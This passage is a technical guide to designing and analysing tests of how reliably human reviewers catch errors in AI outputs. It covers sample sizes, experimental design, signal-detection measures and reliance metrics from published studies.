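Users' beliefs about the error rate also matter. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers checked drafts by another AI. When the instructions gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewers checked no sources in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, they checked at least some sources in every review. People may react less strongly, but a tester who raises the share of errors while describing the tool as "95% accurate" is testing users in a different situation from the one they believe they are in.

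The tester also needs to know the tool's real error rate. As a rule of thumb, *Counting the Bandages* suggests that showing an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* audited outputs with no errors. For a rate below 1%, that is about 300 outputs. The 140 error-free drafts in the paper's own experiment would put the rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence if they were independent, but they came from only 20 sets of source documents, so the real uncertainty is greater.

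### How many incorrect outputs are enough

The precision of the false-acceptance rate depends on the number of incorrect outputs, not on the size of the whole test. Suppose one user reviews 200 outputs with 5% errors. That gives ten incorrect outputs, and if the user accepts five of them, the observed rate is 50%. By the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, the 95% interval around an observed 50% is

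50% ± 1.96 / (2√(*n* + 3.84)),

where *n* is the number of incorrect outputs and the second term is a proportion (0.26 means 26 percentage points). For *n* = 10, the interval runs from about 24% to 76%, so this user might catch three-quarters of the tool's errors or only a quarter. For *n* = 200, it runs from about 43% to 57%. An interval of plus or minus ten points takes about 92 incorrect outputs, which at a 5% error rate means reviewing roughly 1,840 outputs.

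No single user will review enough outputs to encounter many errors at a realistic error rate, but a group can. If 40 users each review 100 outputs, five of them incorrect, the test yields 200 decisions on incorrect outputs. The tester needs to raise the share of errors only when users are scarce or the tool is very accurate. In that case, a smaller group reviewing outputs at the true error rate can show how much the higher share changed users' decisions.

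### Why 200 decisions may count as 70

The interval for 200 decisions assumes that each one is independent, and decisions by the same user are not. Some people accept nearly everything and others check every line. Statisticians measure how alike one person's decisions are with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different people and 1 if they are all the same. If each user makes *m* decisions, the total has to be divided by

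1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

to find how many independent decisions it is worth. Suppose 20 users each judge ten incorrect outputs, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 2.8, so the 200 decisions are worth about 71, and the interval widens from 43–57% to about 39–61%.

Decisions about the same output are also alike, because some errors fool almost everyone. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians made 748 decisions about only eleven incorrect recommendations. Recruiting another 68 clinicians would have doubled the number of decisions without adding any new errors. The result would have been more precise for those eleven errors but not much more informative about the errors clinicians would meet in future. Drawing each user's outputs from a large pool is usually better than showing everyone the same few.

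The usual analysis is a mixed-effects logistic regression. For user *i* and output *j*, it models the log-odds of acceptance as

β₀ + β₁ × correct_j + u_i + v_i × correct_j + w_j,

where correct_j is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The coefficient β₁ is the average gap between correct and incorrect outputs. The term u_i is the user's general readiness to accept, v_i is how much better or worse than average the user separates the two kinds of output, and w_j is how convincing the particular output is. With these terms, the uncertainty in β₁ reflects the numbers of users and outputs as well as the number of decisions. Berger and colleagues used models of this family to allow for repeated judgements of the same case. No model can make up for having very few errors, however, because ten outputs are too few to estimate how much errors vary.

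### Whether users answer before seeing the AI's output

In an answer-first test, users commit to an answer, see the AI's output and may then revise their answer. In an advice-first test, they see the AI's output from the start. If the tool has an accept button, the tester can record certification directly in either kind of test. But many tests ask users only for a final answer, and users whose answer matches the AI's may have given the same answer without it.

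An answer-first test solves this problem because the tester can see each change of mind. If the user first says "benign", the AI says "malignant" and the user's final answer is "malignant", the user has accepted the AI's answer. Cases where the two agreed from the start can't show whether the user accepted it. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of all cases, and in a little over half of those where it was wrong. At the second rate, 200 incorrect outputs would leave only about 113 usable decisions.

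In an advice-first test, researchers have to infer acceptance by comparing users with a control group that works without the AI. Suppose that for one case, 40% of the control group give the same answer as the AI and 60% give another. The potential for change is then 60 percentage points. If 70% of the people who see the AI's answer give that answer, the actual change is 30 percentage points, and the inferred acceptance rate is 30/60 = 50%. Berger and colleagues calculated this rate for every case, then averaged the rates separately for correct and incorrect AI answers.

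This method gives rates only for groups, so it can't identify a user who accepts everything. It is also less reliable with small numbers. If everyone in the control group agrees with the AI, agreement can't rise any further, and Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate for that case to zero. This lowers the average, although nobody had a chance to accept or reject anything. They also replaced negative rates, where people appeared to move away from the AI's answer, with zero. This can raise the average, because some negative rates are due to chance and would have offset positive rates that are also due to chance. A tester could leave out the unanimous cases, keep the negative rates and check whether the conclusion changes.

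The order also affects how people behave. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders in an experiment on reading X-rays. Participants who saw the AI's findings together with the image were at higher risk of anchoring on them, while those who had already made a provisional diagnosis rarely revised it when the AI disagreed. The more recent reanalysis by Berger and colleagues shows a similar reluctance to revise, although most of its AI systems also predate 2025. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. When people disagreed with it, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

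A test should therefore show the AI's advice at the same point as the real tool does, which for most products is before users give their own answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for the user's answer first and four showed the advice at the start (some did both). Acceptance rates from the answer-first experiments describe people who are asked to change their minds, whereas someone certifying a finished draft may never have formed an opinion.

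### The same users with and without AI, or separate groups

A test needs a condition without AI to show whether users would have made the same mistakes alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used one to look for overreliance in people's answers to 122 questions on which its AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 46 of them and wrong on 76. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy well above the unaided level on the questions it got right, but did not meaningfully raise it on the questions it got wrong. Without the unaided level for comparison, low accuracy on those 76 questions could have been due to their difficulty rather than overreliance.

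If the same people work with and without the AI, each person serves as their own comparison, so the test needs fewer participants. But people remember cases and improve with practice. In the colonoscopy study, the doctors waited at least two weeks before seeing the same 504 video clips again with AI advice. In one of the skin-cancer studies that Berger and colleagues used, dermatologists judged the same images first alone, then with AI and finally with AI and explanations. Any improvement could partly come from seeing an image for the third time.

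Separate groups avoid this problem but need more people, because individuals differ greatly in how readily they trust machines. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies, of which 49 used separate groups, 25 used the same people throughout and 22 combined the two. When users are scarce specialists, a good compromise is for each to judge half of the cases with the AI and half without it, with the halves and their order assigned at random.

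### Participants, incentives, time limits and feedback

Most of the evidence comes from people who don't do the job in question. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Lay people are the right participants for testing a symptom checker for the public. If the tool is for radiologists, lay people can help find confusing instructions, but their acceptance rates are weak evidence of how many errors a radiologist would catch.

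Incentives should reflect how harmful each mistake would be in practice. If accepting a wrong dose is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the test should deduct nine points for the first mistake and one for the second. Otherwise researchers may mistake a sensible response to the scoring for overtrust. Epping and colleagues ran a contest on a medical labelling platform, with prizes of $1 to $30 for the 12 best performers. This gave people a reason to try but rewarded all correct answers equally.

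Time limits should match the time available at work, and the tester should record how long each decision takes. Participants with no limit may check more carefully than they could on a busy shift, while a tight limit may lead them to accept outputs just to keep up.

Feedback changes what the test measures. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people who received no feedback did not adjust their reliance to the quality of the adviser at all. The choice of cases for feedback also matters. Epping and colleagues ran a contest in which 290 participants labelled cell images, a fifth of which were cancerous, and received feedback on a separate set mixed in with them. When a fifth of the feedback images were also cancerous, participants missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images were cancerous,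 participants missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, although the proportion of cancerous cells in the scored images was still a fifth.

At work, users often find out months later, or never, that they accepted an error, so the scored part of a test should usually give no feedback, though practice cases can include it. If the real tool shows users how earlier outputs turned out, the test should do the same, with the same delay and the same mix of cases.

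### How the mix and order of cases change the result

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested two versions of a disease-screening tool on 46 lay people in the UK. Participants read a list of symptoms, chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then revise their own. The researchers had trained one version of the AI on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, an example of class imbalance. They then picked 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each version, so that both appeared to be right 50% of the time.

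| | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's correct answer after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Gave up a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 42% | 25% |

The same people were far less willing to follow the second AI, although its accuracy in the test was identical. A tester who used only the dengue-heavy version would have reported severe undertrust, while one who used only the balanced version would have worried more about overtrust. With the dengue-heavy AI, participants also chose dengue more often in their own first answers as the session went on, even before seeing the advice, so those answers were no longer really independent of the AI.

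The study also examined base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. Its instructions described dengue as "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, but dengue was common among the test cases. A participant who believed the instructions had a good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, and the scoring would have counted this as undertrust whenever the diagnosis was correct. This mismatch may therefore explain some of the fall from 55% to 12%. The warning to testers still holds, because an enriched test can easily create the same mismatch.

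The order of cases can also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 14 images with labels from a simulated AI to 364 people recruited online. In most groups one label was wrong, which made the AI about 93% accurate, and the error came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. The pairwise differences were significant only for participants who imagined they were screening for military threats, not for those who imagined they were moderating social media.

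Participants in this experiment did not accept or reject anything, and the 16 groups had only about 23 people each. The experiment does show that a rating taken straight after the last case may reflect that case more than the other 13. The same influence could affect acceptance decisions. The simplest protection is to shuffle the cases separately for each user and record each case's position.

### Why a questionnaire can't replace acceptance decisions

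A trust questionnaire usually gives one score per user for the tool as a whole. Even if the user answers honestly and accurately, that score can't show whether they trust correct outputs more than incorrect ones.

Users' ratings of an assistant also diverge from their behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also reports the correlation mentioned earlier, between trust scores and following advice, separately for each group of participants. It was negative among those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty (−0.35), an explanation of its verdict (−0.17, which could be chance) or no explanation (−0.35). The overall correlation can still be positive if groups with higher average trust also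 follow more advice. A product team that raised trust scores therefore could not assume that any given user would accept more outputs, or that the outputs they accepted would be correct.

Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers had many trust questionnaires but had not validated them specifically for AI, and set out to do so. Scharowski also criticises researchers for defining trust as the percentage of AI predictions that people follow, which is a measure of reliance.

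A questionnaire is still useful for explaining acceptance decisions. When users accept many errors, their ratings can help the tester tell whether they overrated the tool, lacked time to check its outputs, or found checking difficult. The tester should give the questionnaire after the last decision, because questions about trust during the test may prompt users to check more carefully.

### Faults that make a test misleading

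Most design faults leave traces in the data, provided that the tester has recorded every decision with its user, output, position and time taken.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Nearly everyone, including the strongest users, accepts a particular "incorrect" output |
| Planted errors that are too obvious | Users reject planted errors faster and more often than real ones |
| Visible traces of editing | Users reject edited correct outputs more often than unedited ones |
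| Incorrect outputs that concern harder cases | The control group does worse on the same cases without the AI |
| Too many errors in the mix | Users accept fewer outputs of both kinds as the session goes on, or fewer than a group working at the true error rate |
| Too few different errors | Leaving out one incorrect output moves the false-acceptance rate by several points |
| Participants who don't read the outputs | Decisions take less time than reading would, and users accept absurd outputs included as a check |
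| A time limit that is too short | Missing answers cluster on the longest outputs |
| Feedback that teaches the answer key | Users catch more errors late in the test, but only of the kinds they have already seen |
| The same order for everyone | Acceptance of an output can't be separated from its position, and a pilot with shuffled cases gives different rates |

Some of these patterns can also occur in a sound test. An error that everyone accepts may be correctly labelled and very convincing. Such an error is the most valuable item in the test, so the tester should recheck the label before removing it. Acceptance may fall because users have learned something true about the tool. A faulty test can also produce a plausible false-acceptance rate, since obvious planted errors lower the rate and wrong labels raise it. A pilot with about ten users usually reveals the worst problems. The tester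 should write down the rules for excluding outputs and participants before the main test begins.

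## Calculating and comparing the acceptance rates

Suppose two users each review the same 1,000 outputs from a tool that is right 85% of the time. User A accepts nearly all of them, and User B accepts far fewer.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 782 of 850 (92%) | 510 of 850 (60%) |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 105 of 150 (70%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Difference between the rates | 22 points | 40 points |
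| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 88.2% | 94.4% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| c (response bias) | −0.96 | 0.29 |

Reviewer B looks better than reviewer A on every measure of separation, but B also rejects 340 correct outputs, so A is more useful for many purposes.

The difference between the rates is the easiest figure to calculate and explain, and it doesn't change with the AI's accuracy as long as users behave the same way. The share of accepted outputs that are correct does change. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, H the correct-acceptance rate and F the false-acceptance rate, that share is

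*p*H / [*p*H + (1 − *p*)F].

For A, this is 782 / (782 + 105) = 88.2%. People who use the certified outputs will care most about this figure, because it measures how often a certified output is right. Without any review it would be 85%, so A's review adds about three percentage points and B's adds more than nine. But the figure is a poor way to grade a reviewer, because it also depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool were right 95% of the time and A certified correct and incorrect outputs at the same rates as before, A's figure would rise to 96.1%.

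### What d′ and c measure

In 2024 Langer and colleagues proposed treating the oversight of AI as a problem in signal detection, the theory psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Berger and colleagues adopted the idea for AI advice. Each output leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the user accepts every output whose impression is above some cut-off. The distance between the two averages is d′, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between them:

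d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Most spreadsheets have it built in. For A, z(0.92) = 1.405 and z(0.70) = 0.524, which gives d′ = 0.88 and c = −0.96. For B, the z values are 0.253 and −0.842, which gives d′ = 1.09 and c = 0.29. A d′ of zero means the user accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting outputs, and a positive c towards rejecting them.

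Some researchers treat the AI's error as the signal, since an overseer's job is to find errors. A hit is then the rejection of an incorrect output. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so A's bias would be 0.96. Anyone comparing published values of c has to check which convention each paper uses.

If a user moves the cut-off without getting better or worse at judging outputs, the two acceptance rates rise or fall together along a curve. The table shows the correct-acceptance rate at several points on A's and B's curves.

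| False-acceptance rate | Correct-acceptance rate, d′ = 0.88 (A) | Correct-acceptance rate, d′ = 1.09 (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 29% |
| 20% | 52% | **60%** |
| 50% | 81% | 86% |
| 70% | **92%** | 95% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

The figures A and B actually produced are in bold. On A's curve, the gap between the two rates is 8 points at the bottom of the table and 32 points when A accepts 20% of errors, although A's judgement is equally good throughout. A product change that only made A stricter could therefore widen the gap without helping A recognise errors. This is the main reason to calculate d′ as well as the gap.

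These formulas rely on the equal-variance assumption, that impressions of correct outputs and impressions of incorrect outputs are equally spread out. This may well be false, since some wrong answers are absurd and others are nearly perfect, while the right answers might all look much alike. The assumption matters a lot when one user is lenient and the other strict, as here. If impressions of correct outputs varied about 19% more than impressions of incorrect ones, A and B would lie on the same curve and would differ only in their readiness to accept. Two rates per user aren't enough to test the assumption, but testers can check it by asking users how confident they are in each verdict, say from 1 to 6, and calculating H and F at each possible cut-off. If z(H) plotted against z(F) gives a line with a slope of about 1, the assumption is reasonable.

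Sampling error is a problem too, even with 1,000 outputs each. If every decision is independent, the 95% interval for the difference between A's d′ and B's runs from about −0.13 to 0.56, so the test hasn't shown that B is better at spotting errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 150 incorrect outputs. But the difference in c is far too large to be due to chance.

Two smaller problems are common. A user who accepts none of the incorrect outputs has an infinite d′, because z(0) is negative infinity. The usual correction is to add half a case to the number accepted and one to the total, so that 0 of 20 becomes 0.5 of 21, or 2.4%. The other problem is that pooling lenient and strict users can lower d′. Together, A and B accepted 76% of correct outputs and 45% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of 0.83, lower than either user's own. It's better to calculate d′ for each user and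 then average, or to fit a model that lets users differ.

### Which user is better

The choice between A and B depends on how much is lost with each kind of mistake. Let L_a be the loss from accepting an incorrect output and L_r the loss from rejecting a correct one. Under the rule described earlier, A's total loss is 105L_a + 68L_r and B's is 30L_a + 340L_r, so B's loss is smaller only when L_a is more than about 3.6 times L_r. Accepting every output would give a loss of 150L_a, and rejecting every output would give a loss of 850L_r.

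| How much worse it is to accept an error than to reject a correct output | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | Accept everything |
| 1.5 to 3.6 times | User A |
| 3.6 to 17 times | User B |
| More than 17 times | Reject everything |

Nobody needs to review the output of a tool that suggests wording for internal emails. For drug doses, where accepting an error might be nine times as bad as discarding a correct dose, B is better, with a loss of 610 compared with A's 1,013.

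A strong response bias isn't necessarily a fault, then, despite the name. Under the equal-variance model, the best cut-off for a user is

c = ln[(1 − *p*)L_a / (*p*L_r)] / d′.

With a tool that is right 85% of the time, the best cut-off is negative unless accepting an error is at least 5.7 times as bad as rejecting a correct output. If it is twice as bad, A loses 278 and B loses 400. Changing the cut-off could reduce A's loss only to 276, but B could get down to 254 by moving from 0.29 to −0.95 and accepting 93% of correct outputs and 66% of incorrect ones. If B can accept more outputs without becoming less attentive, telling B to do so would be better than replacing B with A. Changing a cut-off may only take an instruction or a different incentive, whereas raising d′ usually takes better evidence, more time or more skill.

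### Agreement without reliance

So far, A and B have accepted outputs by pressing a button. If a test instead counts a user as accepting the AI's answer whenever their final answer matches it, someone who never looked at the AI's answer can score very well.

User C answers the same 1,000 yes/no questions, ignores the tool and is right 80% of the time. C agrees with a correct output whenever C is also correct, which is 80% of the time, and with an incorrect output whenever C is also wrong, which is 20% of the time. C therefore appears to have accepted 680 of the 850 correct outputs and 30 of the 150 incorrect ones. By these measures C does better than both A and B, with a d′ of 1.68 and no bias.

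C's answers are useful as an independent second opinion, since 96% of the outputs C agrees with are correct. But this doesn't show that C relies on the tool wisely, because C's own answers are right only 80% of the time and C would have done better to copy the AI.

The figures of 80% and 20% also depend on C and the AI making independent errors, but the errors of people and AI systems are often correlated. Suppose the same questions are hard for both, so that C is right on 725 of the 850 questions the AI gets right but only 75 of the 150 it gets wrong. C is still right 80% of the time overall, but now seems to have accepted half of the AI's errors. A tester might report that C seriously overtrusts the AI, even though C never saw its outputs.

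Berger and colleagues found strong signs of such shared errors. They looked at cases where one person disagreed with the AI and checked how often a second person, working without the AI, was right. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. If errors were independent, the second person would have been about equally accurate in both situations.

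In 2026, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, catalogued the measures that researchers use for reliance and made the same objection to several popular ones. Without a record of the user's first answer, they argue, an acceptance rate is only a measure of agreement. Two of the medical studies that they reanalysed show how misleading agreement can be:

| | Knee MRI scans | Spinal X-rays |
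|---|---|---|
| Users | 12 radiologists | 7 orthopaedists |
| Cases | 120 | 12 |
| AI | Simulated, 80% accurate | Image classifier, 78% accurate |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Cases in which users switched to the AI's answer | 3% | 19% |

The radiologists were right 79% of the time before seeing the AI's answer. Two sources that are right 79% and 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on about 67% of yes/no questions anyway, so little of the radiologists' agreement with the AI can be due to its advice. The paper's scores imply that when the AI contradicted them, the radiologists adopted roughly 14% of its correct advice and 2% of its incorrect advice. The orthopaedists adopted about 80% of the correct advice that contradicted them and a little under 20% of the incorrect advice. They made only 84 decisions in total, so their rates are very uncertain,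 but the difference from the radiologists is too large to ignore.

### Counting only the disagreements

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this problem by asking users for an answer before showing them the AI's, then leaving out every case where the two answers agree. If User D is right 80% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, and User D's errors are independent of the AI's, the 1,000 outputs divide as follows.

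| D's first answer | AI's answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 680 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 170 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 |

In 170 cases, D was wrong and the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of these cases in which D ends up with the right answer. In another 120 cases, D was right and the AI was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of these in which D keeps the right answer. If D switches to the AI's answer in 102 of the 170 cases and 24 of the 120, relative AI reliance is 60% and relative self-reliance is 80%. User C, who ignores the AI, would score 0% and 100%.

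In a yes/no task, relative AI reliance is the correct-acceptance rate among disagreements, and one minus relative self-reliance is the false-acceptance rate among disagreements, so a tester can calculate d′ and c from them. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people who saw the classifier's advice without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. Their d′ was about 0.04, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. With explanations, the scores were 38.9% and 69.5%, and d′ was about 0.23. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had not simply made people follow the AI more often, since relative self-reliance had not fallen significantly. But the increase in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), so the evidence for better discrimination is weak.

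Neither measure counts errors that D and the AI share, which is a serious drawback for certification. In the 30 cases where both are wrong, D sees a matching answer and signs. These false acceptances are probably the hardest to prevent, and a hospital that wants to know how many errors get past its reviewers needs to include them.

Campagner and colleagues include some of these excluded cases by asking users how confident they are before and after the advice. In their measure of appropriate reliance, a correct answer shared by the user and the AI counts in the user's favour if confidence rises, and a shared wrong answer does if confidence falls. This detects influence that the final answers don't show, but it also credits a reviewer who becomes less confident in a wrong diagnosis and certifies it anyway.

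The two relative measures also compare users on different cases. An expert who is wrong on 5% of cases can show relative AI reliance only on those, which are likely to be the hardest in the set, while a novice who is wrong on 40% can also show it on many easier ones. The expert may therefore score lower without being more stubborn. When a task has more than two possible answers, the user and the AI can give different wrong answers, and neither measure counts a switch from one to the other.

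A tester can't always calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both require the answers the user gave before seeing the AI's, which don't exist if the tool shows its advice first or drafts a four-page letter the user would never have written. Relative AI reliance also has no score if the user's first answers were right wherever the AI was right, because the denominator is zero. With realistic error rates, the denominators are often tiny. If D reviewed 100 outputs with 5% errors, relative self-reliance would be based on about four decisions.

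Campagner and colleagues criticise the small denominators too, and propose odds ratios that use the total number of cases, N. Their "automation bias" score compares the number of times users gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, *x*, with the number of times they kept the right answer, *y*:

[*x* / (N − *x*)] × [(N − *y*) / *y*].

For D, *x* is 24 and *y* is 96, and the score is 0.23. The paper argues that using all 1,000 cases makes the estimate more precise. But the score is close to the plain ratio 24/96 = 0.25, and the other 880 cases contain no information about how D responds to wrong advice that contradicts a right answer. By the formula, a score of 1 corresponds to a relative self-reliance of 50%, since *x* and *y* are then equal, but the paper states that it corresponds to zero. A tester would lose little by reporting the two original rates with their counts instead of the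 score.

### How accurate an advised user will be

Berger and colleagues derive a formula for a user's accuracy after advice. Let *q* be the user's accuracy without the AI, *p* the AI's accuracy, and H and F the acceptance rates among disagreements. They assume that users don't change their minds when the AI agrees with them, and that errors are independent. A final answer can then be right in three ways: both were right from the start, the user was right and resisted wrong advice, or the user was wrong and accepted correct advice. Adding these gives

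*qp* + *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − F) + (1 − *q*)*p*H,

which simplifies to

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*H − *q*(1 − *p*)F.

Final accuracy is the user's own accuracy, plus the errors corrected by following the AI, minus the errors introduced by following it. For D this is 800 + 102 − 24 = 878 right answers out of 1,000, or 87.8%, which is better than D alone (80%) or the AI alone (85%). If the user's errors and the AI's are not independent, a tester can count the two kinds of disagreement directly and substitute those numbers for (1 − *q*)*p* and *q*(1 − *p*).

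Advice improves accuracy only if H/F is greater than

[*q* / (1 − *q*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)],

the user's odds of being right divided by the AI's. For D the threshold is 0.71, so D would benefit even from accepting advice at random. An expert who is right 95% of the time and uses the same tool has a threshold of 3.35. If the expert accepted 60% of correct advice and 20% of incorrect advice, as D does, the ratio would be 3, and accuracy would fall slightly, from 95% to 94.7%. The same tool and the same pair of acceptance rates would help one colleague and harm another.

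Users B and D both accept 60% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones, but B's rates cover all 1,000 outputs, while D's cover only disagreements. If the questions are yes/no and rejecting an output means giving the opposite answer, B gets 630 right, or 63%, by accepting 510 correct outputs and rejecting 120 incorrect ones. D gets 87.8% because D leaves the 710 agreements alone. Readers who find two acceptance rates in a paper should check the denominators first.

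Berger and colleagues used their model to predict whether a user with advice would be more accurate than an alternative in which a second person settles disagreements with the AI, and it was right in 37 of 41 comparisons. The model also helps diagnose what went wrong. In one experiment, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right 87% of the time. People alone were right only 51% of the time, so they had good reason to follow the AI in almost any disagreement and could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. In a task about whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. The users' response bias was already near neutral, and only a large improvement in discrimination would have let them match the alternative. These AI systems are long out of date, but the reasoning applies to any system whose accuracy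 the tester knows.

### Better-matched reliance and worse decisions

Users' decisions need not improve when they accept a more suitable share of outputs, though product teams often assume they will. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows this for yes/no decisions in which users see the AI's recommendation from the start and either adopt or override it. As the discussion of rate matching showed, users who accept the same share of recommendations can differ in accuracy. Users can also reach the same accuracy while accepting very different shares.

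In one of their examples, an AI is right on 70 of 100 cases. A user who accepts 50 of its recommendations at random and overrides the rest gets 50 cases right. Two new kinds of explanation each raise the user's score to 60. With the first, the user accepts only 30 recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, the user accepts 90, including all 30 errors, and the 10 the user overrides are all correct. The two explanations are equal on accuracy alone. The first helps the user recognise correct recommendations, although the user now overrides far too many of them. The second makes the user worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but accuracy still rises because the user accepts more recommendations and most of them are correct.

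Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that a user can't be more accurate than the AI alone without accepting more than 2*p* − 1 of its recommendations, where *p* is the AI's accuracy. For a tool that is right 85% of the time, that threshold is 70%. User B accepts 54%, so B's final accuracy could not have exceeded 69%, whichever recommendations B accepted. User A accepts 88.7% and could in theory have reached 96.3%, but gets 82.7%, which is below the AI's 85%.

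Real experiments can show the same divergence. In one that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right 57.1% of the time, and participants without explanations accepted 59.6% of its recommendations (67% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones). When explanations highlighted gendered features, acceptance fell to 56.5% (63% and 48%). The new rate was closer to the AI's accuracy, which the researchers call the optimal level, but participants' accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.0%. An acceptance rate equal to the AI's accuracy is best only for people who can identify every correct recommendation, and for anyone else, moving towards that rate may raise or lower their accuracy.

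Their equations are useful for reading other people's studies as well. If a paper on a yes/no task reports only the AI's accuracy *p*, the overall share of recommendations accepted *s* and the final accuracy *f*, then the share of all cases in which users accepted a correct recommendation is

(*p* + *s* + *f* − 1) / 2.

Dividing the share of recommendations that were both correct and accepted by *p* gives the correct-acceptance rate. Schoeffer and colleagues took figures from an experiment that Liu and colleagues published in 2021. The AI was right 67.4% of the time, users of one interface accepted 85.9% of its recommendations, and their final accuracy was 61.5%. The formula gives a share of 57.4%, so users accepted 85% of the correct recommendations and, by subtraction, 87% of the incorrect ones. They were therefore no more likely to accept correct recommendations than incorrect ones, which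 is not apparent from the three published figures without this calculation.

The researchers propose a score, Q, for how well users choose which recommendations to accept. It runs from 0 for the lowest possible accuracy at a given acceptance level to 1 for the highest. A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.80. The AI's accuracy is part of the formula, and the score for accepting at random varies, so the researchers are not quite right to recommend Q for comparing studies on the grounds that the AI's accuracy does not affect it. Someone who accepted outputs at random as often as B does would expect a Q of 0.46, compared with 0.15 at A's acceptance rate. Q should therefore be reported with the score expected by chance.

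They also suggest the F1 score, a common measure of classifier performance that combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of correct outputs that are accepted. It's a bad choice for certification because it gives no credit for rejecting errors. A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.73, while someone who accepted all 1,000 outputs without reading them would score 0.92.

Luck can also make a user look valuable in a small test. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes/no cases and a user accepts seven of its recommendations at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an 18.3% chance that the user will be more accurate than the AI. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the user accepts 95 at random, the chance is still 31.4%. A team that finds its users slightly more accurate than the AI should check whether they accepted correct outputs at a higher rate than incorrect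 ones, and whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

### Separating the wrong amount from the wrong cases

Both d′ and c compare users with a perfect judge, whom they may be unable to match using only the information on the screen. Guo and colleagues instead compare users with the rational decision-maker described earlier, who sees only what the user sees. To calculate their measures, reliance loss and discrimination loss, we need four quantities, which we can illustrate with D's 290 disagreements.

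Suppose 190 of the disagreements concern typed documents and 100 concern handwritten ones. The AI is right in 150 of the typed cases and 20 of the handwritten ones. Each right answer earns one point.

1. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Always following it earns 170 points and never following it earns 120, so the baseline is 170.
2. The benchmark is what a rational user would earn by following the AI on typed documents only, which is 150 + 80 = 230. The 60 points between the baseline and the benchmark are the most that combining the person with the AI can add.
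3. Suppose the user in fact follows the AI in 240 cases, where a rational user would follow it in 190. The best possible result for someone who follows it 240 times is to include all the typed documents and 50 handwritten ones, which earns 200 points.
4. The user actually earns 185.

The user loses 230 − 200 = 30 points, or half of the possible gain, by following the AI too often (the reliance loss). The user loses another 200 − 185 = 15 points, or a quarter of the possible gain, by following it in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss), and keeps the remaining quarter. Here it would make sense to first reduce how often the user follows the AI, although this will help only if the user follows it less on the handwritten documents.

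By measuring the loss in points, a tester can ignore harmless deviations. If the person and the AI were both guessing, a user who followed the AI 90% of the time would score the same on average as one who followed it half the time. Unlike a count of right answers, points can also reflect that some errors are worse than others.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues consider whether people adopt correct advice but not whether they reject incorrect advice. This is a fair objection to the reliance level alone, which is only a frequency. It doesn't apply to the full method, because a user who follows wrong advice earns fewer points, and that loss appears in one of the two parts.

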